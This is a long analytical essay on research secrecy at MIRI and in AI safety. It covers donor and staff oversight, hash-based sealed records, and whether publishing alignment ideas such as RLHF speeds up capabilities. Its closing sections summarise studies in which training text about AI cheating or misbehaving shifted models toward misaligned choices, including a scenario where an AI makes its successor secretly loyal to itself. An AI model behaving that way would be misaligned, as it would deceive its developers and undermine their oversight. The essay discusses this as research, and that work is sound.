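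This is what we would expect if most donors became reluctant to fund work they could not see and one large funder made up the difference, but there are other explanations. The 2018 figure includes a single gift of $1.02 million and $951,000 from a winter fundraiser, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser in 2020. Some donors may also have thought that MIRI no longer needed their money because it had so much from Open Philanthropy.

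Shlegeris worried very little about MIRI missing criticism from people who would not have engaged deeply with its work anyway. He was more concerned that MIRI would do worse research because extremely engaged outsiders found it harder to contribute. The distinction is reasonable, but the nondisclosure policy shut out both groups, and MIRI could not easily tell in advance which readers would be engaged.

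He also described a drawback of secrecy between organisations. He had recently talked to a safety researcher from another group, and each knew things from work that they could not tell the other. One of them compared their situation to two people sliding side by side on ice who had pushed off each other and could no longer change course. Shlegeris thought that groups had gone their own ways mainly because they doubted they could convince one another, and that secret arguments made this worse. During the discussion of Kwa's project, someone else reported hearing that MIRI's confidentiality norms had been "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

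Soares had been least worried about failing to help outside researchers. If the closed research was as unsuccessful as he later judged it, outsiders missed few finished insights, but they did miss the chance to learn which approaches MIRI had tried and where each one failed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an EA Forum post, complains that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI has tried, or what succeeded and what failed. It notes that Yudkowsky did link to some papers that he considered failed work on corrigibility, the problem of making an AI accept correction. MIRI had published those papers, so readers can learn from them.

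### Whether secrecy was to blame

The research was very likely to fail under any policy, so its failure doesn't show that closing it was the cause, or even that closing it didn't help. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, and Soares himself called the work "blue sky" research.

Suppose such a project has an 8% chance of success if secrecy helps the researchers and a 3% chance if it hurts them. The chance of failure is then 92% in the first case and 97% in the second. Somebody who started out thinking the two equally likely should respond to the failure by raising the probability that secrecy hurt from 50% to

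0.97 / (0.97 + 0.92) ≈ 51%

The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar for any project that was unlikely to succeed. A success would have been much stronger evidence for secrecy than the failure is against it.

Nobody ran the same project in the open, so there is no direct comparison. The nearest one within MIRI is Agent Foundations. Its published results also fell short of predictions, and Bensinger reported that the leaders considered MIRI's past programmes too slow in general. But much of that work was private as well, so it isn't a clear example of open research. Outside MIRI, many alignment researchers published freely, and MIRI did not think they had made much progress on the central difficulties either. If MIRI was right about that, it is hard to blame secrecy for its failure, since openness would have done no better. Readers who think the open field did well have more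 reason to suspect that MIRI missed something by working apart from it.

How much secrecy hurt the project depends on which of Soares's three possible causes is right. If MIRI wrote the software badly, outside programmers might have noticed, and if the theory was flawed, outside mathematicians might have. If the problem was too hard, publication would have changed little. Soares's uncertainty is also a modest point against the policy. After several years of work, the person who knew the project best could not say what had gone wrong, and almost nobody outside MIRI had seen enough to offer a second opinion.

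Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up the research also remains untested. The project moved too slowly for him, but it might have moved even more slowly in public. His best evidence was that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, and MIRI's experience during the pandemic weakens it. In 2020 many of its researchers lived and worked together in quiet, fairly rural places. MIRI found the benefits surprisingly large, and reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments aimed at decisive questions and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the decision to move away from the closed programme. Small retreats had often led to productive conversations before, and MIRI attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length. It suspected that other features also helped and hoped to build them into daily life, but it did not mention confidentiality among them.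 If much of the effect came from quiet surroundings and good company, a research group could get that benefit and still publish.

MIRI could settle part of this by describing what it tried. It does not seem to have published a technical account of the failure, and it has a reason not to, because it still has hope for the theory and notes that might lead somewhere could be dangerous. By Soares's reasoning in 2018, though, the danger shrinks as AGI gets closer. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Soares had worried about ideas that might come five or ten years after an insight, so on that estimate some of the old notes could still have mattered, but not for much longer.

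Meanwhile, MIRI's silence hurts anyone who has a similar idea. A researcher who wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent can learn that MIRI worked on this from 2017 and had largely given up by the end of 2020, but not which designs it tested, whether the problem was in the theory or the code, or whether her own plan repeats one that MIRI had abandoned.

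## What donors and staff could check

While MIRI's closed programme was running, donors had to decide whether to keep funding research they could not read. Staff could see more of it, but how much more is in dispute. One former researcher says MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on.

### A charity review with little to review

Each December from 2016 to 2019, a pseudonymous donor published a long review of AI safety charities to help others decide where to give. The reviewer read what each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the organisation's budget.

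MIRI's work was hard for outsiders to assess even before it made its research private. In 2017 MIRI told the reviewer that some of its main achievements were informal posts on a research forum. The reviewer preferred to give credit for finished papers, and warned that MIRI might do a lot of valuable work that outsiders could not judge. A year later, after MIRI had announced its nondisclosure policy, the reviewer found that it had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few exceptions such as "Embedded Agency".

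The reviewer was not hostile to secrecy. They thought researchers should not publish safety work that might advance capabilities, and they did not want donors to push anyone into revealing dangerous ideas for money. But donors who fund everybody with an important secret will sooner or later fund a charlatan. The reviewer listed three other reasons why an organisation might publish nothing:

- It has failed to produce anything publishable.
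- Its staff enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets.
- It is doing something bad and doesn't want to get caught.

The reviewer did not accuse MIRI of failure, self-deception or misconduct, but a donor who sees no papers can't easily tell these apart from successful secret research. Misconduct is the least plausible of the three in MIRI's case, since it announced its policy openly and spent a good deal of time helping the reviewer understand its work. In 2019 the reviewer added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and so probably believed their work was important. Honest people can still fail or deceive themselves, though, and the reviewer noted that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on something pointless.

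The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years, but wrote in 2018 that they could not "in good faith" do so again when it disclosed so little. They also mentioned MIRI's large budget and reserves. They gave instead to groups whose output they could assess, including a research centre at Berkeley that published a lot, and raised the same objection to MIRI in 2019. This case involves only one donor, but it documents the fundraising problem Soares had predicted, which MIRI's accounts alone cannot establish.

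The 2019 review also gave an example of what outside critics can find. Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The reviewer thought they were mostly wrong, but agreed that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work those researchers criticised. The reviewer suspected that secrecy had since made MIRI more isolated. MIRI answered that a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its papers on the subject. Both the criticism and the acceptance were possible because MIRI had published the theory, whereas outside philosophers could not have pointed out any similar misunderstandings in its closed research.

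### What MIRI's supporters replied

One reader of the 2019 review, who still endorsed donating to MIRI, had mixed feelings about the secrecy but was not worried about abuse. This reader had found MIRI's technical papers confusing even when they were public, and had supported MIRI because its leaders reasoned well about subjects the reader did understand. The reader also doubted that openness had ever brought much scrutiny, since most academics and companies had ignored MIRI's work. A few serious outsiders, such as Paul Christiano, had engaged with it, mainly to say that they didn't see why it would succeed. The reader thought it unlikely that any of them would have proved that it couldn't succeed.

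Another commenter pointed to an important exception, in which Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's research and then made a substantial donation because it liked the logical induction paper. MIRI's supporter agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought the work "pretty terrible" before the paper. According to the earlier charity reviews, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after an equivocal assessment, and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. The reviewer wrote that Open Philanthropy made the larger grant largely because one of the people it consulted was impressed by logical induction.

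This is the best evidence in the exchange, and it favours publication. MIRI needed only one capable reader whom a funder trusted, and that reader needed a finished result. Open research also let Open Philanthropy state its doubts precisely. Daniel Dewey, who led its grants for technical AI work, published an assessment that put the chance of the mathematical programme being very helpful at around 10%. A donor could disagree with that figure and say why, but nobody outside MIRI could produce a comparable estimate for the research it began in 2017.

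MIRI's supporter conceded part of this, saying they relied heavily on MIRI's annual reports and its small number of clear results to judge how the research was going. They wanted MIRI to keep writing up a few results, fearing that otherwise they might learn after five years that the research had been doomed for some time. They found it reassuring that MIRI had admitted to slow progress in 2019, because an organisation trying to mislead donors would more likely have claimed that all was well. The reviewer gave such reports little weight, thinking they mostly reflected how inclined an organisation was to sell itself. In hindsight the report was accurate, since MIRI's leaders stopped making the programme their main effort a year later.

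The supporter also joked that the reviewer had complained in successive paragraphs that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding its best research. But a donor who can't see the work has to allow for both, since donors may be wasting their money on bad research or other researchers may be missing good research.

A commenter whose research MIRI funded accepted that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, but did not think a secrecy policy should disqualify it. They argued that a charity can spend part of its budget on secret research, just as it can on managers, and still be the best place to give. On this view, a donor in 2019 should have asked whether MIRI's public output alone was worth the $6 million it spent that year. If so, the donor could treat any useful secret work as a bonus.

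This is a sensible way to handle missing information if the secret work does no harm. Managers seldom worsen the problem their charity is trying to solve, but MIRI feared that its private ideas might do so. A leak or a misjudgement could therefore mean that the secret work did more harm than good.

### A request for lists and budgets

The same problem came up in December 2025, by which time MIRI was mainly working on policy and communications. A reader of its fundraising appeal asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The reader granted that MIRI might have good reasons to withhold research, but thought withholding it was a poor way to raise money from the public. If MIRI considered some projects too dangerous to describe, it could still say roughly what kind of projects they were, how many hours they had taken, whether they were still active and whether they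 had led to anything.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI did not publish exhaustive lists of its outputs because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of infohazards. It did publish some lists, and budget breakdowns in some years. The employee said MIRI was looking for donors who would accept many failures in return for an occasional great success, and that donors who wanted to buy a known product should give elsewhere.

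The reader objected that other effective altruist organisations also change direction and run unusual projects, but still have to explain to donors which ones succeeded and how they could tell. The employee replied that they personally considered the Agent Foundations research a clear success, along with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They thought an ambitious research push had been the right bet although it produced essentially nothing. They also said that people at MIRI seemed "pretty calibrated" about their projects' chances, meaning that their estimates matched how often projects succeeded.

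Outsiders can check the first of these claims by reading the papers, and anybody can read the book. They can't check the claim about calibration, because that would require a list of past estimates and their results. The closest thing to such a list that MIRI had published was Scott Garrabrant's scored predictions for 2018.

If the employee is right, a good part of MIRI's silence toward donors came from wanting to stay flexible. That is a much weaker reason to withhold an account of past spending than the one people had assumed, which was that MIRI's ideas were dangerous. An outsider could not have told the two motives apart. The employee was giving a personal view many years after MIRI adopted the policy, so the balance between the motives may have been different in 2018.

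### What one researcher said about secrecy among colleagues

The 2018 charity review expressed hope that MIRI's staff would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Staff could do this only if they knew what was going on.

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and left before it announced the nondisclosure policy. In October 2021, she wrote about her time there and in the circle around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She said that MIRI became very secretive about research after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner, around early 2017. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about.

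According to Taylor, she and other researchers were told not even to ask what their colleagues were working on, because someone might then have to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to describe their own work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She later identified the executive as Soares.

She also said she was discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI, on the grounds that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner. After leaving MIRI, she published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous they were. She said such pressure was also hard to talk about, because people who aren't allowed to discuss the limits on their speech can't easily object to them.

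Taylor's account is hard to reconcile with Soares's claim in 2018 that closed research would let colleagues share half-formed ideas freely. Under the rule Taylor described, a researcher had to ask a manager who might be interested in an idea. That is closer to the limits Conjecture placed on internal information sharing in 2022. Taylor had left by the time Soares made his case, so MIRI may have relaxed the rule by then, or closed retreats may have been an exception to it.

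### Reasons to keep secrets from colleagues

Taylor's description of the rule started a long argument on LessWrong. One commenter called secrecy within a research group "nuts". If MIRI wanted people who understood the alignment problem to get ahead of the rest of the world, it needed them to be as productive as possible. Researchers are more productive when they can talk to one another without asking permission.

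Another commenter replied that armies, intelligence agencies and computer security teams routinely give trustworthy people only the information they need for their work. The commenter argued that anybody can make a mistake, and that reducing the risk of a leak takes more and more effort as the risk approaches zero. It is easier to assume that somebody will eventually slip up and limit what that person knows. The first commenter thanked them for the explanation and admitted to not having thought carefully about how to design an organisation.

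Others added practical reasons. A group that waits until it has a dangerous secret before writing its rules may write them too late. One commenter argued that limited access can also make hiring easier. If all staff see everything, everyone has to trust each new engineer, but if engineers see only their own projects, one researcher's trust may be enough. The commenter still thought that openness among colleagues was probably better overall.

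These are good arguments for dividing up access to research, but they don't fully justify a rule against asking. Taylor argued that the rule hid only one extra fact, who was working on a secret project, and that nobody could work out much about AI from that. MIRI could have let people say "I'm on a secret project" and nothing more, an answer Conjecture's written policy later allowed. Taylor inferred that the real motive might have been to isolate and control people, though perhaps nobody had planned it.

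That inference goes further than the evidence. A small organisation under pressure can easily adopt a clumsy rule, particularly if its managers have never handled secrets before. One commenter suggested that many researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than tracking what they were allowed to say. Taylor answered that the rule had been mandatory. Both could be true, since researchers may welcome a mandatory rule that saves them effort. However, the commenter's impression was second-hand, while Taylor had worked there.

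The comparison with armies and intelligence agencies also leaves out independent oversight. In many democracies, inspectors and legislators with security clearance can examine secret programmes and question the people who run them. An employee who knows only one project can report a concern to somebody who can see the others. MIRI has a board, but there is no public sign that anybody independent of its leaders had the job of examining its closed research.

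### The comparison with Leverage

Taylor was responding to an essay by Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research. Leverage was a Bay Area organisation that studied psychology and had its own plan to save the world. Taylor claimed that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, though she did not want to argue about which was worse.

A commenter who had recently talked to many people about Leverage disagreed. They thought secrecy and fear of leaks had been "drastically higher" there than anywhere else they had seen in the community, and alleged that Leverage had lied to and threatened people to prevent criticism. They had never written up their own bad experiences with Leverage, and were fairly confident that they would have felt very differently about similar experiences with MIRI or CFAR. Readers could not check this comparison either, because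 the commenter gave no specific evidence, partly because of their own confidentiality agreements. They asked readers not to take the allegations at face value.

The commenter may well be right that Leverage was much more secretive, but that doesn't contradict Taylor's specific claims about MIRI. The commenter also acknowledged that MIRI might have controlled information more than they had realised, and thought that some of its leaders had underestimated the downsides of secrecy.

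### The dispute over Taylor's account

The most popular reply to Taylor's first post came from Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known bloggers. He said she had left out her association with Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become a severe critic of it, and he blamed Vassar for encouraging people to distrust MIRI. Yudkowsky and others agreed that the omission was serious. The score from readers' votes on Taylor's post fell from above 200 before Alexander's comment to 61 two months later, when his comment had 382.

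Taylor answered that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She said she had felt that people around her were behaving harmfully before she discussed it with Vassar, and that talking to him had been a relief. She also said that MIRI's leaders had discouraged contact with people who might undermine their worldview. For example, she said Soares had objected to Vassar distracting his employees, but she later added a note that Soares said he had been talking about someone else.

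The omission matters for judging how Taylor interpreted MIRI's motives, since her friends' suspicions may have influenced her. It matters much less for judging whether somebody told her not to ask colleagues about their work. In these exchanges, MIRI's defenders mostly explained why such a rule might be reasonable and did not deny that it had existed.

Taylor's account of a conversation with Soares is less certain. She wrote that he told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, declined for safety reasons to say how they fit together, and encouraged her to work it out herself. Soares replied that he had not meant to call this probable and had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. Taylor maintained that she had interpreted him reasonably at the time.

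A critic went through the follow-up line by line and accused Taylor of repeatedly presenting inferences as events. The critic quoted her as saying she had been given "the claim that MIRI already knew about a working AGI design". The current version says only that an exchange implied this. The change improves her account, but it also shows why readers should separate what she was told from what she inferred. The critic also rejected a comparison between MIRI's rule and the way cults keep their members apart. Cults try to stop members from telling each other about mistreatment, whereas MIRI's rule, as Taylor described it, covered only research.

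Taylor's broader complaint was that staff and donors could not test MIRI's justification for secrecy. MIRI asked them to make sacrifices because of extraordinary claims about its importance, but withheld the information they needed to judge those claims. It said the information was dangerous, which they could not verify without seeing it. This complaint is the practical counterpart of her theoretical argument about infohazards and hidden conflict, and it doesn't depend on who was right about the conversation with Soares. It applies less well to the mathematical research that MIRI continued to publish.

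All this evidence comes from a few people, several of them in dispute with one another, who were mostly describing events from about four years earlier. Taylor's report of the rule against asking is first-hand and specific, so it deserves more weight than her theories about motive or other people's impressions of what researchers preferred, but it describes only one period at MIRI. Thomas Kwa's later confusion over what Soares wanted kept private suggests that Soares may have meant the rule less strictly than his staff understood it.

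### How to check work without publishing it

An organisation with real secrets can still let others check some things about it. The simplest method, which the reader proposed in 2025, is to publish facts about projects and leave out the ideas. MIRI did some of this by publishing its total spending and the number of people it hired, and by announcing when its main programme had failed. It does not appear to have published the hours or money spent on each closed project. A rival could learn where to look from even a short description, but this risk is small for a figure such as the hours spent on a project that has ended.

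Trusted outsiders could also read the secret work. The 2018 charity review suggested that major donors might do so and then vouch for it to smaller donors. The reviewer added that if MIRI was already doing this, it had not said so publicly. It is unclear whether anyone at Open Philanthropy read the closed research before it made its later grants. Conjecture planned to consult outsiders before publishing private work, but only about whether release was safe, which would not tell a donor whether the research was good.

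Outside reviewers have to be both independent and discreet, and such people are hard to find in a small field. The 2016 charity review called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI "painful to read" and said that analysts would ideally not live with the people they assess or date their co-workers. An outsider from a university mathematics department would have fewer such ties, but MIRI would have less reason to trust them with a secret.

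Delayed release lets everyone check the work eventually. MIRI did this with logical induction: according to MIRI's supporter in the 2019 discussion, it spent almost six months deciding whether to release the result, and the published paper then persuaded Open Philanthropy. But MIRI set no deadlines in its 2018 policy. The charity reviewer knew of something that MIRI had withheld in 2010 and never released, and wondered whether MIRI had forgotten about it.

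Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quoted on secrecy and status, gave a reason to set deadlines for ending secrecy. He thought secrecy could work well for a short time, while people kept the habits they had learned in open work. But over the years, members of a secret project would settle more of their technical disputes by political strength, because they could not call in outside experts. A critic answered that the US National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, and that it probably discovered an important codebreaking method years before academics did. Decline may therefore not be inevitable, but a deadline would still let donors find out later whether their trust had been justified.

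Sealed records would let a group prove afterwards what it had known and when. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of letters in alphabetical order, and two years later he revealed the Latin sentence they spelled. Today a researcher can run a document through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody can feasibly recover a long document from the string, and changing a single comma in the document would produce a different one. When the researcher releases the document, anyone can run the same program to confirm that the text is the original. If the text is short or predictable, the researcher should add random characters before hashing it, so that nobody can identify it by testing likely guesses.

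This method has an obvious loophole. Suppose someone seals 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

They could then open the successful prediction and never mention the others. To prevent this, they would have to announce how many records they had sealed and promise to open all of them on a fixed date. Even then, a sealed record would show that an idea was early, but nobody could tell whether the idea was good until they opened the record.

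MIRI does not seem to have used sealed records for its closed research, although they would have suited its forecasts. Garrabrant could have predicted the progress of all the work, public and private, and published only a hash of the predictions. A year or two later, MIRI could have revealed the predictions and published a score for each area without describing any result. Outsiders would still have had to trust the scores, but they could have checked that nobody had changed the predictions.

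In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor suggested that people with secret knowledge could demonstrate it by winning bets or contests, as Renaissance mathematicians did. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia used a secret method for cubic equations to solve all 30 problems a rival had set him. Taylor complained that people at MIRI who seemed to claim dangerous knowledge had not demonstrated it this way. Her critic answered that anyone who knew how to build AGI would have good reason not to show off. A contest also needs problems whose answers both sides can verify. Tartaglia's rival could check each answer by substituting it into the equation, but there is no similar test for whether somebody has become less confused about how minds reason.

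## Whether publishing safety ideas does harm

A published idea makes dangerous AI arrive sooner only if several things go wrong, and people who disagree about secrecy often disagree about how likely each one is.

### Four conditions

A published safety idea does harm overall only if all of these are true:

1. The idea works on large systems as well as in a small test.
2. The developers who could use it don't already know it.
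3. At least one of them adopts it.
4. The gain in capabilities does more harm than the idea does good for safety.

Suppose a new idea has a 10% chance of working. If it works, it has a 30% chance of being new to the leading developers, and if it is new, a 20% chance that one of them adopts it. If one does, there is a 50% chance that the harm exceeds the benefit. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the risk shrinks:

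0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.003

So about one such idea in 330 does harm. If a harmful idea brings powerful AI forward by a week, publishing one of these ideas brings it forward by about half an hour on average. Millidge would probably have put the first two figures lower, since he kept recognising supposedly dangerous ideas from older papers.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier conditions being met. An idea that works is much more likely to find users than an average idea, so multiplying four overall averages gives too low an answer.

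The larger problem is that a calculation based on typical ideas leaves out exceptional ones. If one idea in 5,000 is a breakthrough that brings powerful AI forward by two years, that adds 730 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.15 days, or about three and a half hours, to the expected effect of publishing a random idea. This is seven times what all the ordinary cases contribute. Defenders of secrecy can therefore agree that nearly every idea is harmless and still think publication is risky on average. They can also argue that publication can't be undone.

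But if breakthroughs are one in 50,000, they add only about 20 minutes, and nobody can tell these two rates apart. Even on the first set of numbers, the total expected effect is about four hours. If an hour counts the same on both sides, withholding a randomly chosen idea makes sense only when doing so delays safety research by less than that. The case for silence is much stronger when an author has a specific reason to think an idea is exceptional.

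### Steiner's technology tree

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, argued that no piece of research is good or bad in isolation. He imagined a player in a game where unlocking one technology makes certain others easier to reach. The most distant technologies include superintelligent AI, and humanity wins if somebody unlocks a good version before a bad one. Some of the other players want to discover as much as possible, some want profit, and some are rushing towards the nearest superintelligence, good or bad. Others share the player's goals but are hard to coordinate with.

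In this game, a technology is good if getting it for free would improve humanity's chances, given what everyone else is likely to do. A result that helps when developers are cautious could therefore do harm when they are hasty. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an EA Forum post, makes a similar point. It gives no simple rule for telling which areas of AI are safe to advance, and says researchers have to work out who would receive their ideas and what those people would do with them.

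Steiner described two ways alignment research can help people who don't care about alignment. In one of them, the research is useful to them for the same reason it is useful for safety. An AI that does what its users want is a better product, so a method for producing one will sell. He was less worried about this kind of research, because a method good enough to make a bad AI feasible should also help with a good one. He still feared that it would make large systems profitable before anybody understood how to make them safe.

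Other research is only a step towards alignment, and people can also use it for other purposes. A researcher might study robustness, the ability of a system to cope with unusual inputs, as part of a larger safety plan. A developer could then use the result to make a system competent in new areas and ignore the rest of the plan. Steiner worried most about such work when it might unlock an entirely new capability, and much less when it would make existing products 5% better.

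Steiner also disputed the common reply that a few safety researchers can't matter much among so many others. He guessed that about 300,000 people worked on AI and 300 on alignment. But the 2022 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that subfield's output. Many of the 50 dealt with narrow problems in current products, whereas someone who took superintelligence seriously would study the kinds of robustness that matter for building it. His "guesstimate" was that there were effectively about ten others.

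This is a good reason not to divide one's influence by the size of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence that one's work greatly affects when powerful AI arrives, because robustness is one of many things a developer needs, and a tenth of the progress on it could still be a very small part of the total.

Steiner nevertheless favoured publication in most cases. If a result would be harmful for others to know, he thought researchers should usually not do the work at all. He accepted secrecy for someone who learned something surprising halfway through a project, and expected organisations close to building superintelligence to have more reason for it. Otherwise he thought that "hoarded secrets drop in value rapidly", and that MIRI and Anthropic had little strategic reason to expect much from unpublished work.

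His game has no rule for what players should do when they disagree about which technologies are good. When a reader raised this in the comments, the reply was that a researcher should take other people's disagreement into account but sometimes go ahead anyway. That is sensible advice for one person, but it doesn't address the unilateralist's curse.

### The case of human feedback

RLHF, the method of training models on people's preferences, meets the first three conditions more clearly than any other alignment research. It worked on large models, its developers worked on it before most companies had tried it, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. People still disagree about how much it sped up AI development and whether its benefits justified that.

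In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. The critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2% to 5%. Paul Christiano, who wrote the post, was probably happy to accept that figure. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. He estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

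The critic thought the estimate of one or two weeks was too low because the extra money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, perhaps making it three to five times as harmful. That would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had perhaps shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

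All of these estimates depend on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between them. He and others thought ChatGPT took off mainly because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation. One user disagreed because they had found the older model's dialogue unimpressive and ChatGPT's obviously better on the first day. Readers also pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two models, including the data.

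The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for insulting its users in early 2023. One well-informed commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behaviour suggested that a company needed RLHF to make a product people would pay for, which would be good evidence for the critic's view.

Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF before long. A commenter replied that in that case his work had achieved nothing for safety either. That doesn't follow, because having a method earlier gives safety researchers more time to study its failures. It also gives companies more time to sell it, so the two effects still have to be compared. Christiano saw another advantage in an early start, because he thought that without RLHF people would underestimate what AI could do for longer, and progress would then be more abrupt when they found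 out.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) rejected both arguments. It said that something obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to anyone else. For example, it said that a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting for a few years before it became widely known. If this history is right, ideas that work can stay obscure for long enough to matter, which is a reason to keep quiet about some of them.

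Conjecture's other main argument was that small gains early on have large effects later because progress is exponential. This is only partly right. Suppose the level of AI doubles every year and a new technique raises it by 1%. AI will then reach any later level sooner by

log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014 years

or about five days. The gap between the two levels widens every year, but the time saved stays at five days. To save more, the technique has to make progress itself faster, for example by attracting investors, which is what the critic thought ChatGPT had done. Conjecture was on firmer ground when it said that many researchers who each excused a small acceleration could together cause a large one, and that money and prestige encourage people to find such excuses.

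*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a later contribution to the argument, treats RLHF as both alignment and capabilities work. On this view, the right complaint is that RLHF sped up AI too much for the amount of safety it provided. This framing is better than asking which category RLHF belongs to, although nobody has measured either the speedup or the safety benefit.

Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF for language models inside OpenAI, so OpenAI could have used it in ChatGPT even if they had never published it. The RLHF case is therefore a better argument against doing certain research at an AI company than against publishing it. The H3 architecture is a clearer example of outsiders building on a published safety result. Neither case shows that a safety researcher's publication gave a leading developer a major capability it would otherwise have lacked for long.

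### Whether an outside idea matters more in 2026

Most of these arguments date from 2023 or earlier. By 2026 the leading laboratories were withholding much of their own research and using AI to do part of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a small public example of such use of AI in Anthropic's safety research. Claude, the company's model, drafted ethical problems, answered them and then rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles. Training a model on the finished set reduced its rate of misbehaviour in the paper's tests to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

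Laboratory secrecy makes it more likely that a developer already has any given idea, and harder for an outsider to find out, because the published literature no longer shows what the leading companies know. If AI systems can produce many plausible ideas, one more from outside adds less, particularly when the computing power to test them is scarce.

The same systems could make an obscure idea easier to use. John Wentworth's "Nobody Cares" model assumed that engineers ignore most theory. An AI system that searches old posts and tries out what it finds would reduce the protection this provides. In the invented example, suppose the chance that a working idea is new falls from 30% to 10%, while the chance that somebody adopts a new one rises from 20% to 60%. The chance of both stays at 6%. The two changes could easily cancel out for a typical idea, but an unusual one that the laboratories had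 not considered would be more dangerous than before.

Some safety researchers now want to speed up certain capabilities on purpose. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* proposes measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions that have no answer key, such as those in philosophy, in the hope that this will help safety research more than it helps capabilities. The deconfusion MIRI sought involves many such questions. If models become good at them, unpublished, half-formed insights will lose value faster, because other people can ask a model to look for the same ones.

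### Text that might teach models to misbehave

A newer argument for silence is that warning about a particular kind of AI misbehaviour could make it more likely, even if no developer adopts any published idea. Companies train language models on text from the internet, including stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people and resist being shut down. When a company then asks a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may draw on those descriptions.

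Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, made the worry prominent in March 2025 with *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explained in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* why it would keep publishing stories about AI going wrong. It thought the later stages of training, when developers reward particular behaviour, shape a model far more than the text it first learns from. Claude, for instance, behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like a robot from a film.

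The group also discussed an earlier Anthropic experiment, the clearest evidence at the time. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more, but further training on the model's behaviour removed nearly all of the difference, leaving a slight, unexplained increase in one condition. The researchers also added the documents in a separate stage after the main training, where the documents probably had more influence than the same text would have had among billions of other pages.

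### What happened when researchers varied the text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the worry more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch and changed only what the training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The main training stage, pretraining, used 500 billion tokens (fragments of words), and a shorter stage, midtraining, used another 50 billion.

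The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For a second, they removed most documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents described AI systems misbehaving, and the other's described AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high.

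The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but had no counterparts for the second. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before any further training:

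| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The models chose the misaligned action less often when text about AI was removed from their training data, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes them choose it more. But adding roughly five billion tokens about misbehaving AI made only a small difference on the first group of questions and none on the second. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and neither figure estimates how often an AI system would try to deceive its developers in real situations.

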